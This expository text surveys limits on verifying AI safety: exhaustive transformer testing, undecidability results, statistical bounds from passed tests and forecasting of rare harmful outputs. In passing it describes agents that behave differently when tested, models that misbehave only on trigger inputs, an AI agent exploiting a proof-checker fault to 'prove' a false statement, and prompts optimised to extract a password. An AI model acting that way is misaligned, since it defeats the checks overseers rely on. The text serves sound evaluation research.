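A laptop could run the whole test for a tiny transformer with two layers, two possible tokens and numbers limited to −1, 0, 1 and plus or minus infinity. With these limits, 1 + 1 overflows and r is 2, so C₁ is the number of ways to choose 2 items from 6, which is 15. Such transformers give an output at every position, so running the 2¹⁵ = 32,768 texts of length 15 also tests all shorter ones.

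The bound is too large to be practical for anything resembling a real language model. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers, a width of 768 and 64 numbers per head. With ordinary 16-bit numbers, F is about 63,000 and r about 10¹², so for two transformers of that size C₀ is about 10³²⁸. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, C₁ is larger still. Henry and colleagues say their constants are too large for realistic numerical bounds, and suggest that training with far fewer possible values might help. They also show that any general bound must grow at least in proportion to the number of layers and to F, which limits how much better proofs could shrink it.

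Real models also fall outside the theorem. It covers transformers without normalisation layers or positional information, although one extension adds attention heads that see only the most recent tokens. It also assumes that the order of terms does not affect a sum and that the sum eventually overflows. Software that rounds after every addition can violate these assumptions. In a common 16-bit format, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so a running total can get stuck there and never overflow.

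A second theorem in the same work covers two transformers that disagree on a few texts. Suppose they differ on at most a fraction ε of random texts up to some length K, where all texts are equally likely. If K is large enough compared with C, they differ on less than 3ε of random texts at any greater length. For the tiny transformer and ε = 0.001, K = 76 is enough. The bound is only for random texts, so it may not hold for the texts users write, which look nothing like random tokens, or for those an attacker chooses.

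### What an evaluator would have to compare with

The theorem establishes only that two transformers are the same. To use it for safety, an evaluator needs a reference transformer known to meet the specification on every text. The reference must use the same vocabulary and number format, and its size must be known because it affects C.

An evaluator can easily supply the reference for a cap on an activation. The evaluator replaces the model's output with an alarm that is 1 if the activation exceeds 100 and 0 otherwise, which may take an extra layer, and compares the modified model with a transformer that always outputs 0. If the two agree on every text up to length C, the activation never exceeds 100 on any text. Henry and colleagues use the same always-zero transformer in one of their proofs, where a model with 2m layers agrees with it on every text shorter than m tokens but differs at position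 m. For an activation cap, the only obstacle to using the theorem is the size of C.

The same method works for a cap on a probe's score, but that score is only a proxy for deception. To test for deception itself, the evaluator would need a reference that gives the right verdict on every text, and such a reference would already be a perfect deception detector.

An earlier, trusted version of the model would be a poor reference. The theorem requires identical outputs at every position of every text up to length C, so any improvement in the new version would make it fail the comparison. Even if the two versions matched, the evaluator would still need a separate proof that the old one was safe on texts of every length.

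## What do undecidability results show about real, finite machines?

Complete test suites depend on facts already proved about one kind of system. If agents can run any computation with unlimited memory, having their full source code does not remove the need for such facts. The code and the inputs together determine everything an agent does, but no program can determine from the code, for every such agent, whether its list of open subtasks can ever exceed 50. Real machines have limited memory, and researchers disagree about how much that changes the result's relevance to them.

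### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, started on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this correctly in every case. Suppose a program D could. Then we could write another program, G, that takes any program's code as input and uses D to predict whether that program stops when given its own code. G loops forever if D answers yes, and stops if D answers no. When we run G on its own code, it does the opposite of what D predicts, so D is wrong about G and can't exist.

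Running a program until it stops confirms that it stops, but no method can eventually confirm every case of running forever. If one existed, we could run it alongside the program. Eventually, either the program would stop or the method would confirm that it never will. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in 1953 to properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can decide in every case which ones have it.

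Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, so it does not directly cover a cap on an internal quantity. Two agents can give the same output on every input while one keeps a list of 3 subtasks and the other a list of 300. Showing that such a cap is undecidable therefore takes a separate argument. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) give whether an AI system ever reaches a certain internal state as an example of what the theorem covers, but the function a system computes does not settle that question either.

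### A cap that depends on another computation

For any program M and input w, one can write an agent that simulates M on w in separate memory, without touching its list of subtasks, and opens 51 subtasks if the simulation stops. The list exceeds 50 exactly when M stops on w, so a tool that could decide for every agent whether its list stays within 50 would solve the halting problem. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the same construction with a harmful action in place of the 51 subtasks.

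Anyone who reads this agent's code can see that it opens no subtasks before the simulation ends and 51 afterwards. But working out whether the simulation ends can be as hard as any question in mathematics. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Mathematicians have found no counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program will pass any feasible test, but proving it safe would require proving the conjecture.

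*Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026), which also avoids relying on Rice's theorem, states the conditions that the construction needs. The simulation must not break the rule while it runs, and must not prevent the violation that follows it. A list of subtasks meets both conditions, but some quantities do not. Suppose a deterministic agent takes no inputs, and q is its total memory, including its record of which instruction comes next. Simulating M could break a cap on q whether or not M ever stops. A cap of 50 bits on q is decidable, because a tester can run the agent until it either needs a fifty-first bit or returns to an earlier state, and one of these must happen within 2⁵⁰ steps.

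### What finite evidence can confirm when the code is available

Pérez-Acle imagines a gatekeeper who reads a program's code and has unlimited time to decide whether to let it run. The gatekeeper uses a rulebook that certifies programs only from finite evidence a machine can check. A rulebook can cover every program that breaks a cap, because the step at which the program breaks it is the evidence. But no sound rulebook (one that never certifies a program wrongly) covers every program that respects the cap.

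For some requirements, evidence cannot confirm every case of compliance or every case of violation. One example is the requirement that a program eventually answer every input. Given M and w, one program reads a number n, simulates M on w for n steps, then loops forever if M has stopped and answers 0 if it has not. This program answers every input exactly when M never stops. A second program ignores its input, simulates M on w, and answers only if M stops, so it violates the requirement exactly when M never stops. A rulebook that covered all the compliant programs, or all the non-compliant ones, could therefore be used to confirm every case in which a machine runs forever.

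The same is true of confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as publishing the same sequence of values whichever of two secrets the program receives. Two sequences that agree so far may differ later, and a sequence that has fallen behind may still catch up.

More generally, Pérez-Acle proves that finite evidence can confirm a requirement on visible behaviour only if a computer can list finite records of events such that a program meets the requirement exactly when it produces at least one of them, whatever else it does. "Calls the audit function on input 0" satisfies this condition. A requirement may fail it because further behaviour can break the requirement, as with a cap, or because no finite amount of behaviour is enough to meet the requirement, as with answering every input.

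No finite record of runs can settle whether a list is bounded. If opening a subtask counts as a visible event, there is also no general way to confirm from the code that the list has a cap, or to confirm that it has none.

When a requirement has the right form, a checker can confirm it by running the program and watching for one of the records. Access to the code therefore does not expand the set of requirements on visible behaviour that some method can confirm for every program that meets them. Torabi Dashti and Basin reached a similar limit for black-box tests because their testers lack information about what the system can do, whereas Pérez-Acle's gatekeeper has all the information but no procedure that always extracts the answer from it.

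### The safe program that a rulebook misses

For any sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that the rulebook does not certify. For a cap of 50 subtasks, the program searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to certify the program itself, and opens 51 subtasks if it finds any. (A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the rulebook certified the program, the search would succeed and the program would break the cap. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it, so the search never ends and the program opens no subtasks.

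The missed program contains a copy of the rulebook's checker plus instructions whose length does not depend on the checker, so it is longer than the checker by a constant number of bits. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters, and the extra instructions took 938 to 949 characters. Adding the missed program to the rulebook as a special case does not make the rulebook complete, because the new rulebook misses another program built in the same way.

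Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow this argument and conclude that the missed program is safe. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, turn this into a result about AI systems that check programs. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer, and trusted if people assume that it is accurate. For any system that is both, they construct a program that always stops. People who trust the system can easily prove this, but the system can never classify the program as one that always stops. The people's proof relies on their assumption that the system is accurate, not on being cleverer than the system. Panigrahy and Sharan note that looser definitions of accuracy and trust may avoid this limitation.

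### Time limits and random programs

If a cap applies only to the first T steps, a checker can always get the right answer by running the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is right about every program can be much faster. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on the program's own code, then breaks the cap if the checker passes it and does nothing if the checker rejects it, so any verdict the checker reaches well before step T is wrong.

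Such a program can be short, because writing down T takes few digits. If T is a trillion steps, it takes 40 bits to write down, but the checker must still run for a number of steps roughly proportional to T. In the worst case, checking a program in advance is therefore no faster than running it in a sandbox and blocking the forbidden action if the program attempts it. A checker can be faster on every program only if it sometimes makes mistakes or declines to answer.

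Pérez-Acle ran eight checkers against programs built to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that simulated all the steps was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the steps and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were wrong every time.

Random programs are much easier to check, and Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial, not typical". Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test 2.9% and a 32-step test 0.2%. Across all lengths, a 64-step test missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

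Longer tests did not remove every kind of error. For confidentiality, tests of 64 steps or more still rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. Each of the rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined at 1,024 and 4,096 steps published the same endless sequence for both secrets, but at different speeds, so one run had always published less of it when the test stopped.

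These figures leave out programs that Pérez-Acle's methods could not classify, and a program that breaks the rule very late could easily be one of them. The figures also describe instructions chosen at random, whereas training shapes an agent's behaviour. An agent that recognises tests and behaves differently during them is more like the programs built to defeat a checker than the random ones.

### Better test generators

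Developers increasingly use AI models to find inputs that make a system fail. A model that has learned from every known failure should find new ones much faster than random search, but Kang and Kim prove that such a model can't turn testing into a general decision procedure. In their set-up, a generator proposes test cases for a program, a checker runs each case for a limited number of steps, and a stopping rule determines how many cases to try. The procedure reports "unsafe" if any case produces a violation, and "no violation found" otherwise.

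A report of "unsafe" is always correct, because the procedure has found a violation that anyone can check. But whatever generator and stopping rule it uses, as long as a computer can run both, the procedure reports "no violation found" for infinitely many unsafe programs. If it made this mistake on only finitely many programs, someone could list them in a table and correct the verdict whenever one came up. The corrected procedure would then classify every program correctly, which is impossible because the question is undecidable.

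The theorem rules out a generator whose failure to find violations would prove, for every program, that there are none. But it gives no error rate, and a generator could be wrong about infinitely many programs without being wrong about any that anyone would ever deploy. A better generator can still be very valuable because it finds more of the violations within the same budget.

### Does finiteness remove the problem?

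All of these results except the one on time limits assume that programs can use unlimited time and memory, which no real machine has. Melo and colleagues argue that developers should take advantage of real machines' limits. A network with a fixed number of layers always finishes its computation, and if its input is L bits long, there are only 2ᴸ possible inputs. Checking them all would decide any property that a program can check on each input and output. An agent that calls the network in a loop may never stop, but a counter that ends the loop after a fixed number of steps guarantees that it does.

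Even if every run stops, whether an agent respects the cap can be undecidable unless its inputs are also limited. We can adapt an example from Pérez-Acle to show this. An agent reads a number n, simulates M for n steps, opens 51 subtasks if M has stopped by then, and finishes. Every run ends, but the agent respects the cap on all inputs exactly when M never stops. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the input size.

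They also acknowledge that a decidable property may be infeasible to check, and that a system that always stops may still be misaligned. They recommend keeping the number of steps near 2⁸⁰ rather than 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Even 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, would take a million computers about 38 years at a billion steps per second each.

Pérez-Acle replies to the argument from finiteness that a machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ states, which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶ for one kilobyte. Kang and Kim make the same point about testers, who can never check every state in practice. Pérez-Acle adds that an always-correct checker would need on the order of 2ᵐ steps in the worst case, but proves this only for checkers that must judge every program over its first 2ᵐ steps, including programs that use more than m bits of memory. For programs confined to m bits, Pérez-Acle proves only that the checker itself needs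 roughly m bits of memory or more.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) makes the more cautious claim that checking one finite system at a time is PSPACE-hard in the worst case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. If some method of checking were always fast, all those problems would have fast solutions, which complexity theorists generally doubt.

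### Trakhtenbrot's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita also argues directly against Melo and colleagues, using a theorem from 1950. Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them. The objects might be moments and memory cells, with a relation that records which symbol each cell contains at each moment.

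The proof uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, from start to stop. A complete run is finite, so the sentence is true in some finite structure exactly if M stops. Its negation is therefore true in every finite structure exactly if M never stops. A program that listed all the sentences true in every finite structure would eventually confirm, for each program that runs forever, that it never stops.

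A computer can therefore check a property of any one finite system, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary property holds in all finite systems. Gumbau Mezquita argues that advanced AI needs the wider guarantee, because a system that modifies itself could turn into any of them. This objection is fair if the system can keep moving to larger computers without limit. If it must stay on one machine with N bits of memory, every version it can become is one of the machine's 2ᴺ states. Checking them all is infeasible in practice, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not rule it out, because the number of states is finite.

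Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can decide for every system whether the modification leaves its safety status unchanged. He infers that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after the modification, but his own example shows that this does not follow. In it, "safe" means that a program answers every input, and the modification makes the program run forever on every input except 0. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so the decision is trivial. Whether the modification changes a program's safety status is undecidable in this example only because we may not know whether the program was safe to begin with.

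### Engineers choose their programs

Undecidability is a property of questions about infinitely many programs. For one particular agent, the question has a correct answer, and some program prints it, even if nobody knows which program that is. The theorems therefore can't show that a particular agent is impossible to verify.

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to Alfonseca and colleagues on the grounds that a problem can be undecidable in general but solvable for particular programs. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Likewise, engineers can reason about specific programs, and they can write them so that the reasoning is easy. They have even proved that an operating system correctly implements its specification.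 Kang and Kim agree, and call it a misreading of undecidability to conclude that no particular program can be proved safe.

A gatekeeper doesn't need to judge every program either. Pérez-Acle shows that a checkable set is enough if it includes every program the gatekeeper must admit and none that it must refuse. The Linux kernel has a verifier of this kind for eBPF, a system for running small extension programs inside the kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

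A simple rule that rejects every program it can't prove safe may reject many safe ones. Pérez-Acle examined all small models with three, four and five states and admitted only those that did not contain the forbidden action. This never let an unsafe model through, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9% with three states to 47.3% with five. More careful methods certified the safety of 98.2% of all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions. The number of safe programs rejected for lack of proof thus depends heavily on the programs and the method.

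Alfonseca and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system might run arbitrary programs as part of its work. CSER answers that developers could build it not to. That answer is harder to accept for coding agents, whose job includes writing and running new programs, but a cap on their list of subtasks may still be provable. If only one small program can change the list, a proof about that program is enough, whatever the agent's other code does. A limit on deception can't currently be proved this way, because nobody has a definition of deception that a proof could use.

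The counter-argument is also limited because, as CSER acknowledges, a system can be predictable in principle and still too complicated for anyone to predict in practice. Most developers of large models choose an architecture and a training process rather than the finished program, so they can't assume they will know how to verify the result. Neither undecidability nor the existence of proofs for other programs shows whether they will succeed.

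Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof of safety tells us anything about a deployed system. The program that checks the proof must accept only valid proofs, the underlying theory must be consistent, the formal specification must mean what people think it means, and the mathematical model must match the real machine. The first condition can fail in practice. In 2026 the developers of Lean, a widely used proof checker, fixed three faults that AI testing had found, and an AI agent had used one of them to "prove" a false statement.

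### Two broader claims of impossibility

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound procedure never certifies a misaligned system, a complete one never rejects an aligned system, and a tractable one runs in time polynomial in the system's size. Part of the argument is that verification is undecidable for systems that can run any computation, and NP-hard for ordinary feedforward networks. Agarwal notes that language models with a fixed context window and finite precision are not in the undecidable class, so only the NP-hardness applies to them. Like the other theorems, this one is about procedures that must judge every network, so a particular network may still be easy to verify.

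The rest of the argument is less convincing. Agarwal reasons that a tractable verifier can query only finitely many inputs, so a misaligned system could always differ from an aligned one somewhere else. This is the familiar limit on black-box tests, but a verifier with white-box access can also read the parameters. In Agarwal's main example, a system has a single parameter θ, outputs 1 for every input above θ, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 is sound, complete and fast.

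Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden ReLU neurons. A method that calculates guaranteed bounds on the output certified at most 49% of the region where the safety property was supposed to hold. This shows only the weakness of that method, because the 32 neurons divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, the network is linear on each piece, and an exact method could check them all.

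The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Let x be a record of one interaction with an AI system, including the input, the output and the policy that the output must follow. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) proves that, for any sound formal theory and any large enough n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy, and x has complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search the theory's proofs for one of such a statement and print the x in it. That program would need only enough space to describe the theory and n, so it would be much shorter than n, which contradicts the statement that x has complexity above n.

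This is a version of a theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, and the obstacle is having to prove the claim about complexity. Hasan concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant records above a certain complexity, but certifying a record does not require proving how complex it is. Suppose the policy is that an agent's list of open subtasks must never exceed 50 during one finished run, and x includes the log of that run. A program can count the open subtasks at every step, however complex the log is.

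## How much do passed tests say about rare and extreme values?

The longest list in the 3,000 runs had 31 subtasks, but this cannot confirm that the agent never exceeds 50. It may still support the weaker claim that the agent rarely does, provided the testers drew the runs at random from the mix of tasks the agent will meet in use. Let p be the probability that a run exceeds 50 subtasks within its first 1,000 steps, after which the testers stopped watching.

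### The rule of three

If runs are independent and each exceeds the cap with probability p, the probability that all n runs stay within it is (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, if one run in 1,000 exceeds the cap on average, there is about a 4.97% chance that 3,000 runs will all stay within it. Observing 3,000 runs within the cap therefore supports, at 95% confidence, the claim that fewer than 0.1% of runs exceed it.

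For other values of n, the 95% upper bound on p is the solution to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.00. When p is small, the left side is close to −np, so the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

A rate just under 0.1% still allows about 1,000 violations in a million runs. To support a rate below one in a million, the testers would need about three million clean runs. The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound over repeated use, not the chance that p is below 0.1%.

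The rule assumes nothing about how long the list can get, and it also works with the largest reading in place of the cap. Let v be the smallest length that at most 0.1% of runs exceed. More than 0.1% of runs reach v, so the chance that all 3,000 tests stay below v is under 5%. If any test reaches v, the largest reading is at least v, so at most 0.1% of runs exceed that reading. The largest reading was 31, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of runs go above 31.

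The limit on p depends on the runs being independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of ten runs on each of 300 tasks, and a task either always breaks the cap or never does. Then the last nine runs of each task add no information, and the limit on p is 3/300, or 1%.

### Right once and right every time

Real models fall between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and from those answers the researchers estimated how often it would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers. The five best models got 96% to 98% of single answers right, but would get all 16 right for an estimated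 85.8% of families on average.

Small differences between models on single answers became large on families. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on families.

Gemini 4 Neon got 96.8% of single answers right. If its errors had been independent, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only 59% of the time, but it scored 85.8% on families because its errors were concentrated on certain questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall on families came from questions that a model missed all six times, and half from questions that it missed only sometimes. Repeating the first kind of question reveals little, because one try already exposes the fault. For the second kind, even six correct answers out of six show only that the error rate on that question is below 39%, at 95% confidence.

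Passing one question is also weak evidence that a model will pass close variants of it. In one family of four variants, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three. These error rates do not apply to ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that some model had already failed.

### One failure in a billion hours

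Aircraft requirements of fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour prompted Littlewood and Strigini's best-known paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), as they recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The 1993 paper considers a system that has run for t hours without failing, and an observer who knows nothing else about it. If the observer initially thought every failure rate equally plausible, the chance that the system survives another s hours is t/(t + s). The system therefore has an even chance of surviving another t hours. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 114,000 years.

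The same reasoning applies to runs. After 3,000 clean runs, the chance that the next million are all clean is about 0.3%. An observer who starts more optimistic gets a higher probability, but most of that confidence comes from the initial optimism rather than the tests.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. A failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight means one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Testing for that long would take 1.14 million years with one machine, or 114 years with 10,000. They also considered systems in which several separately written programs check one another. The calculated reliability is excellent if the programs fail independently, but confirming that they do would also take more testing than anyone can do.

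According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that extremely high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

Unlike aircraft engineers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a system at once, so the obstacle is cost rather than time. Supporting a rate below one in a billion takes three billion clean runs, which would cost $30 million even at one cent each, and a run of 1,000 steps costs far more than a cent. In principle, the count also starts again whenever the developer changes the model.

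### Why an average is harder than a rate

A developer might prefer to limit the list's average peak length, for example to 20 subtasks. If the list can grow without bound, this limit is harder to test than a cap, even though it seems less strict.

Suppose a quantity is 0 in every run except one in a million, when it is a billion. Its true average is 1,000. With 3,000 tests, there is a 99.7% chance of missing the exception and measuring an average of 0. If the exception turns up once, the measured average is 333,333, and more occurrences only raise it, so 3,000 tests can never give an average near 1,000.

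Raghu Raj Bahadur and Leonard Savage proved in 1956 that no statistical method can solve this problem in general. Suppose a method calculates an upper limit on the true average from n readings, and the limit is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution with a finite average. Then the method must give infinity as the limit at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless.

1. Take any distribution F and any number M, however large.
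2. Make a second distribution G by replacing each draw from F, with a tiny probability ε, by a value so enormous that the average of G exceeds M.
3. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, a sample of n readings from G contains no replaced value and looks exactly like a sample from F.
4. On samples from G, the method must give a limit above M at least 95% of the time. On samples from F it must therefore do so almost as often, and since ε can be as small as we like, at least 95% of the time.
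5. This holds for every M, so no finite limit is high enough.

Because the length of a list is never negative, tests can provide strong evidence against a limit on the average peak length even when they cannot support that limit. Testers can count every peak above 100 as 100, which can only lower the average. If the lowered average of 3,000 runs is 40, they can reject "the average is at most 20" with high confidence.

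Supporting it requires knowing something about how large or variable the peaks can be. The table shows, at 95% confidence, how far the true average could lie above the average of 3,000 runs. It uses Hoeffding's inequality when the maximum is known and Cantelli's when the standard deviation is known.

| What the testers already know | Possible excess over the sample average |
|---|---|
| No peak exceeds 100 | 2.2 |
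| No peak exceeds 10,000 | 223 |
| The standard deviation is at most 30 | 2.4 |
| Only that the average is finite | No limit |

If the 3,000 peaks average 12 and no list can exceed 100, the true average is at most 14.2 at this confidence level, which is below 20. But the 3,000 runs cannot establish that maximum of 100, because it is a fixed cap, which tests cannot confirm. The standard deviation depends on an average of squares, so Bahadur and Savage's argument applies to it too. To justify the cap, the testers need something like a line of code that rejects a hundred-and-first entry.

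### Extrapolating past the largest reading

If the largest of 3,000 peaks is 31, the rule of three shows only that the chance of a peak above 50 is below 0.1%. Extreme value theory is meant to give a more informative estimate, based on how quickly peaks become rarer as they get higher.

Its central result concerns the amount by which readings exceed a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, as the threshold rises, the probability that the excess is greater than y approaches

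(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is negative, the tail (the upper end of the distribution) stops at a definite maximum. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), and each further step up is rarer by the same factor. If ξ is positive, large values thin out much more slowly.

Suppose 30 of the 3,000 peaks are above 25. Each row of the table gives a shape and a scale for which about one of those 30 peaks should exceed 31, so a largest reading of 31 is unsurprising in all three cases. The figures are calculated as if list lengths could take any value, not just whole numbers.

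| Shape ξ | Scale σ | Highest possible peak | Expected runs above 50 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 2.4 | 37 | 0 |
| 0 | 1.8 | None | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | None | 2.7 |

The choice of shape matters a great deal, and 30 readings are too few to determine it. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, gives the standard error of an estimate of ξ as roughly (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of readings above the threshold. With 30 such readings and ξ near zero, the standard error is 0.18, about the gap between adjacent rows of the table.

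Zhou's experiments show how small samples can distort such estimates. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a small language model's inputs appeared to raise the ξ of its toxicity scores by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard check of whether the formula fitted the data had found no problem in the smaller experiment. By Zhou's calculation, reliably detecting a true difference of 0.1 takes at least 1,570 readings above the threshold, or about 31,400 prompts if 5% of readings exceed it.

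The measurement scale can also distort tail estimates. Zhou's toxicity scores are probabilities, so they pile up just below 1. On that scale, four models seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no maximum, and refitted the top 1%, every estimate of ξ was between −0.18 and 0.

### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious use of this theory on language models so far. They measured the probability that each test query would produce a harmful answer, which they call the query's elicitation probability, rather than recording whether it did. This probability is informative even when every answer in the test was harmless.

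The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is often small but not zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

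Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score higher. If the points lie near a straight line, Jones and colleagues extend the line to estimate the scores of rarer queries. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻²⁰, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻¹⁰. On a straight line, the exponent halves each time queries become ten times rarer, so one query in 10,000 reaches 10⁻⁵ and one in 100,000 reaches about 0.3%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and saw no failures would therefore have reason to expect some in a larger deployment.

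The main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated queries for each. Using samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, the researchers forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, up to 900 times as many as in the sample. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The share within a factor of ten was 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000.

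The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues did much better at predicting how often a model would choose power-seeking or similar options in multiple-choice questions, where the average error for the worst case was 0.06 orders of magnitude.

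They suggest that forecasts for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice the largest range they checked, and the line may bend over that range.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in the public dataset WildChat. The score was the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

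They trace the errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight up to the size of the deployment and that the test set contains the kinds of query that will turn out worst. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts had been optimised by an algorithm to extract a password. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The highest scores in the test set then came only from ordinary prompts, and fitting the line more carefully could not correct for that. On some other measures of WildChat conversations, such as reply length, the forecast was too high on average, so adding a fixed safety margin would not solve the problem either.

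Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until its worst cases become predictable. In the password experiment, this training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold and also lowered the risk itself. But they warn that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of what people care about.

Angell and colleagues report better results with extreme value theory. To estimate the individual probabilities, they altered a model's activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely it was from the original. An answer that is 1,000 times less likely from the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model repeatedly. With these estimates, they found they could accurately predict average and worst-case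 harm on queries they had not tested.

### When the tests do not resemble deployment

The discussion so far assumes that the tests and the deployment draw on the same mix of inputs. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but did not test what happens when it fails. Without it, even the rule of three gives no limit on failures in deployment.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyses models that misbehave only on certain trigger inputs. The inputs can be quite ordinary. A developer may test a self-driving car almost entirely on clear roads and then sell it to someone who lives where it snows all winter. Let ε be the share of trigger inputs in testing, δ their share in deployment, and L the difference in average loss between trigger inputs and the rest, where loss measures harm on a scale from 0 to 1. A passive tester draws m inputs at random from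 the test mix and then estimates the average loss in deployment. Srivastava proves that, for any method of estimation, the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

for either the unsafe model or a safe one that behaves identically on all other inputs.

Suppose L is 1, each test input has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a trigger, and half of all inputs in deployment are triggers. The chance that 10,000 tests contain no trigger is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 90.5%, so the bound is 0.125 × 0.905 = 0.113.

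A short argument gives a bound of 0.226, twice Srivastava's. The true average loss in deployment is 0 for the safe model and 0.5 for the unsafe one. When no trigger appears, the testers see the same results from both models and must give the same estimate. The errors of any such estimate for the two models add up to at least 0.5. An estimate of 0.25, for example, is wrong by 0.25 for each model. No trigger appears 90.5% of the time, so the expected error for at least one of the models is at least 0.226.

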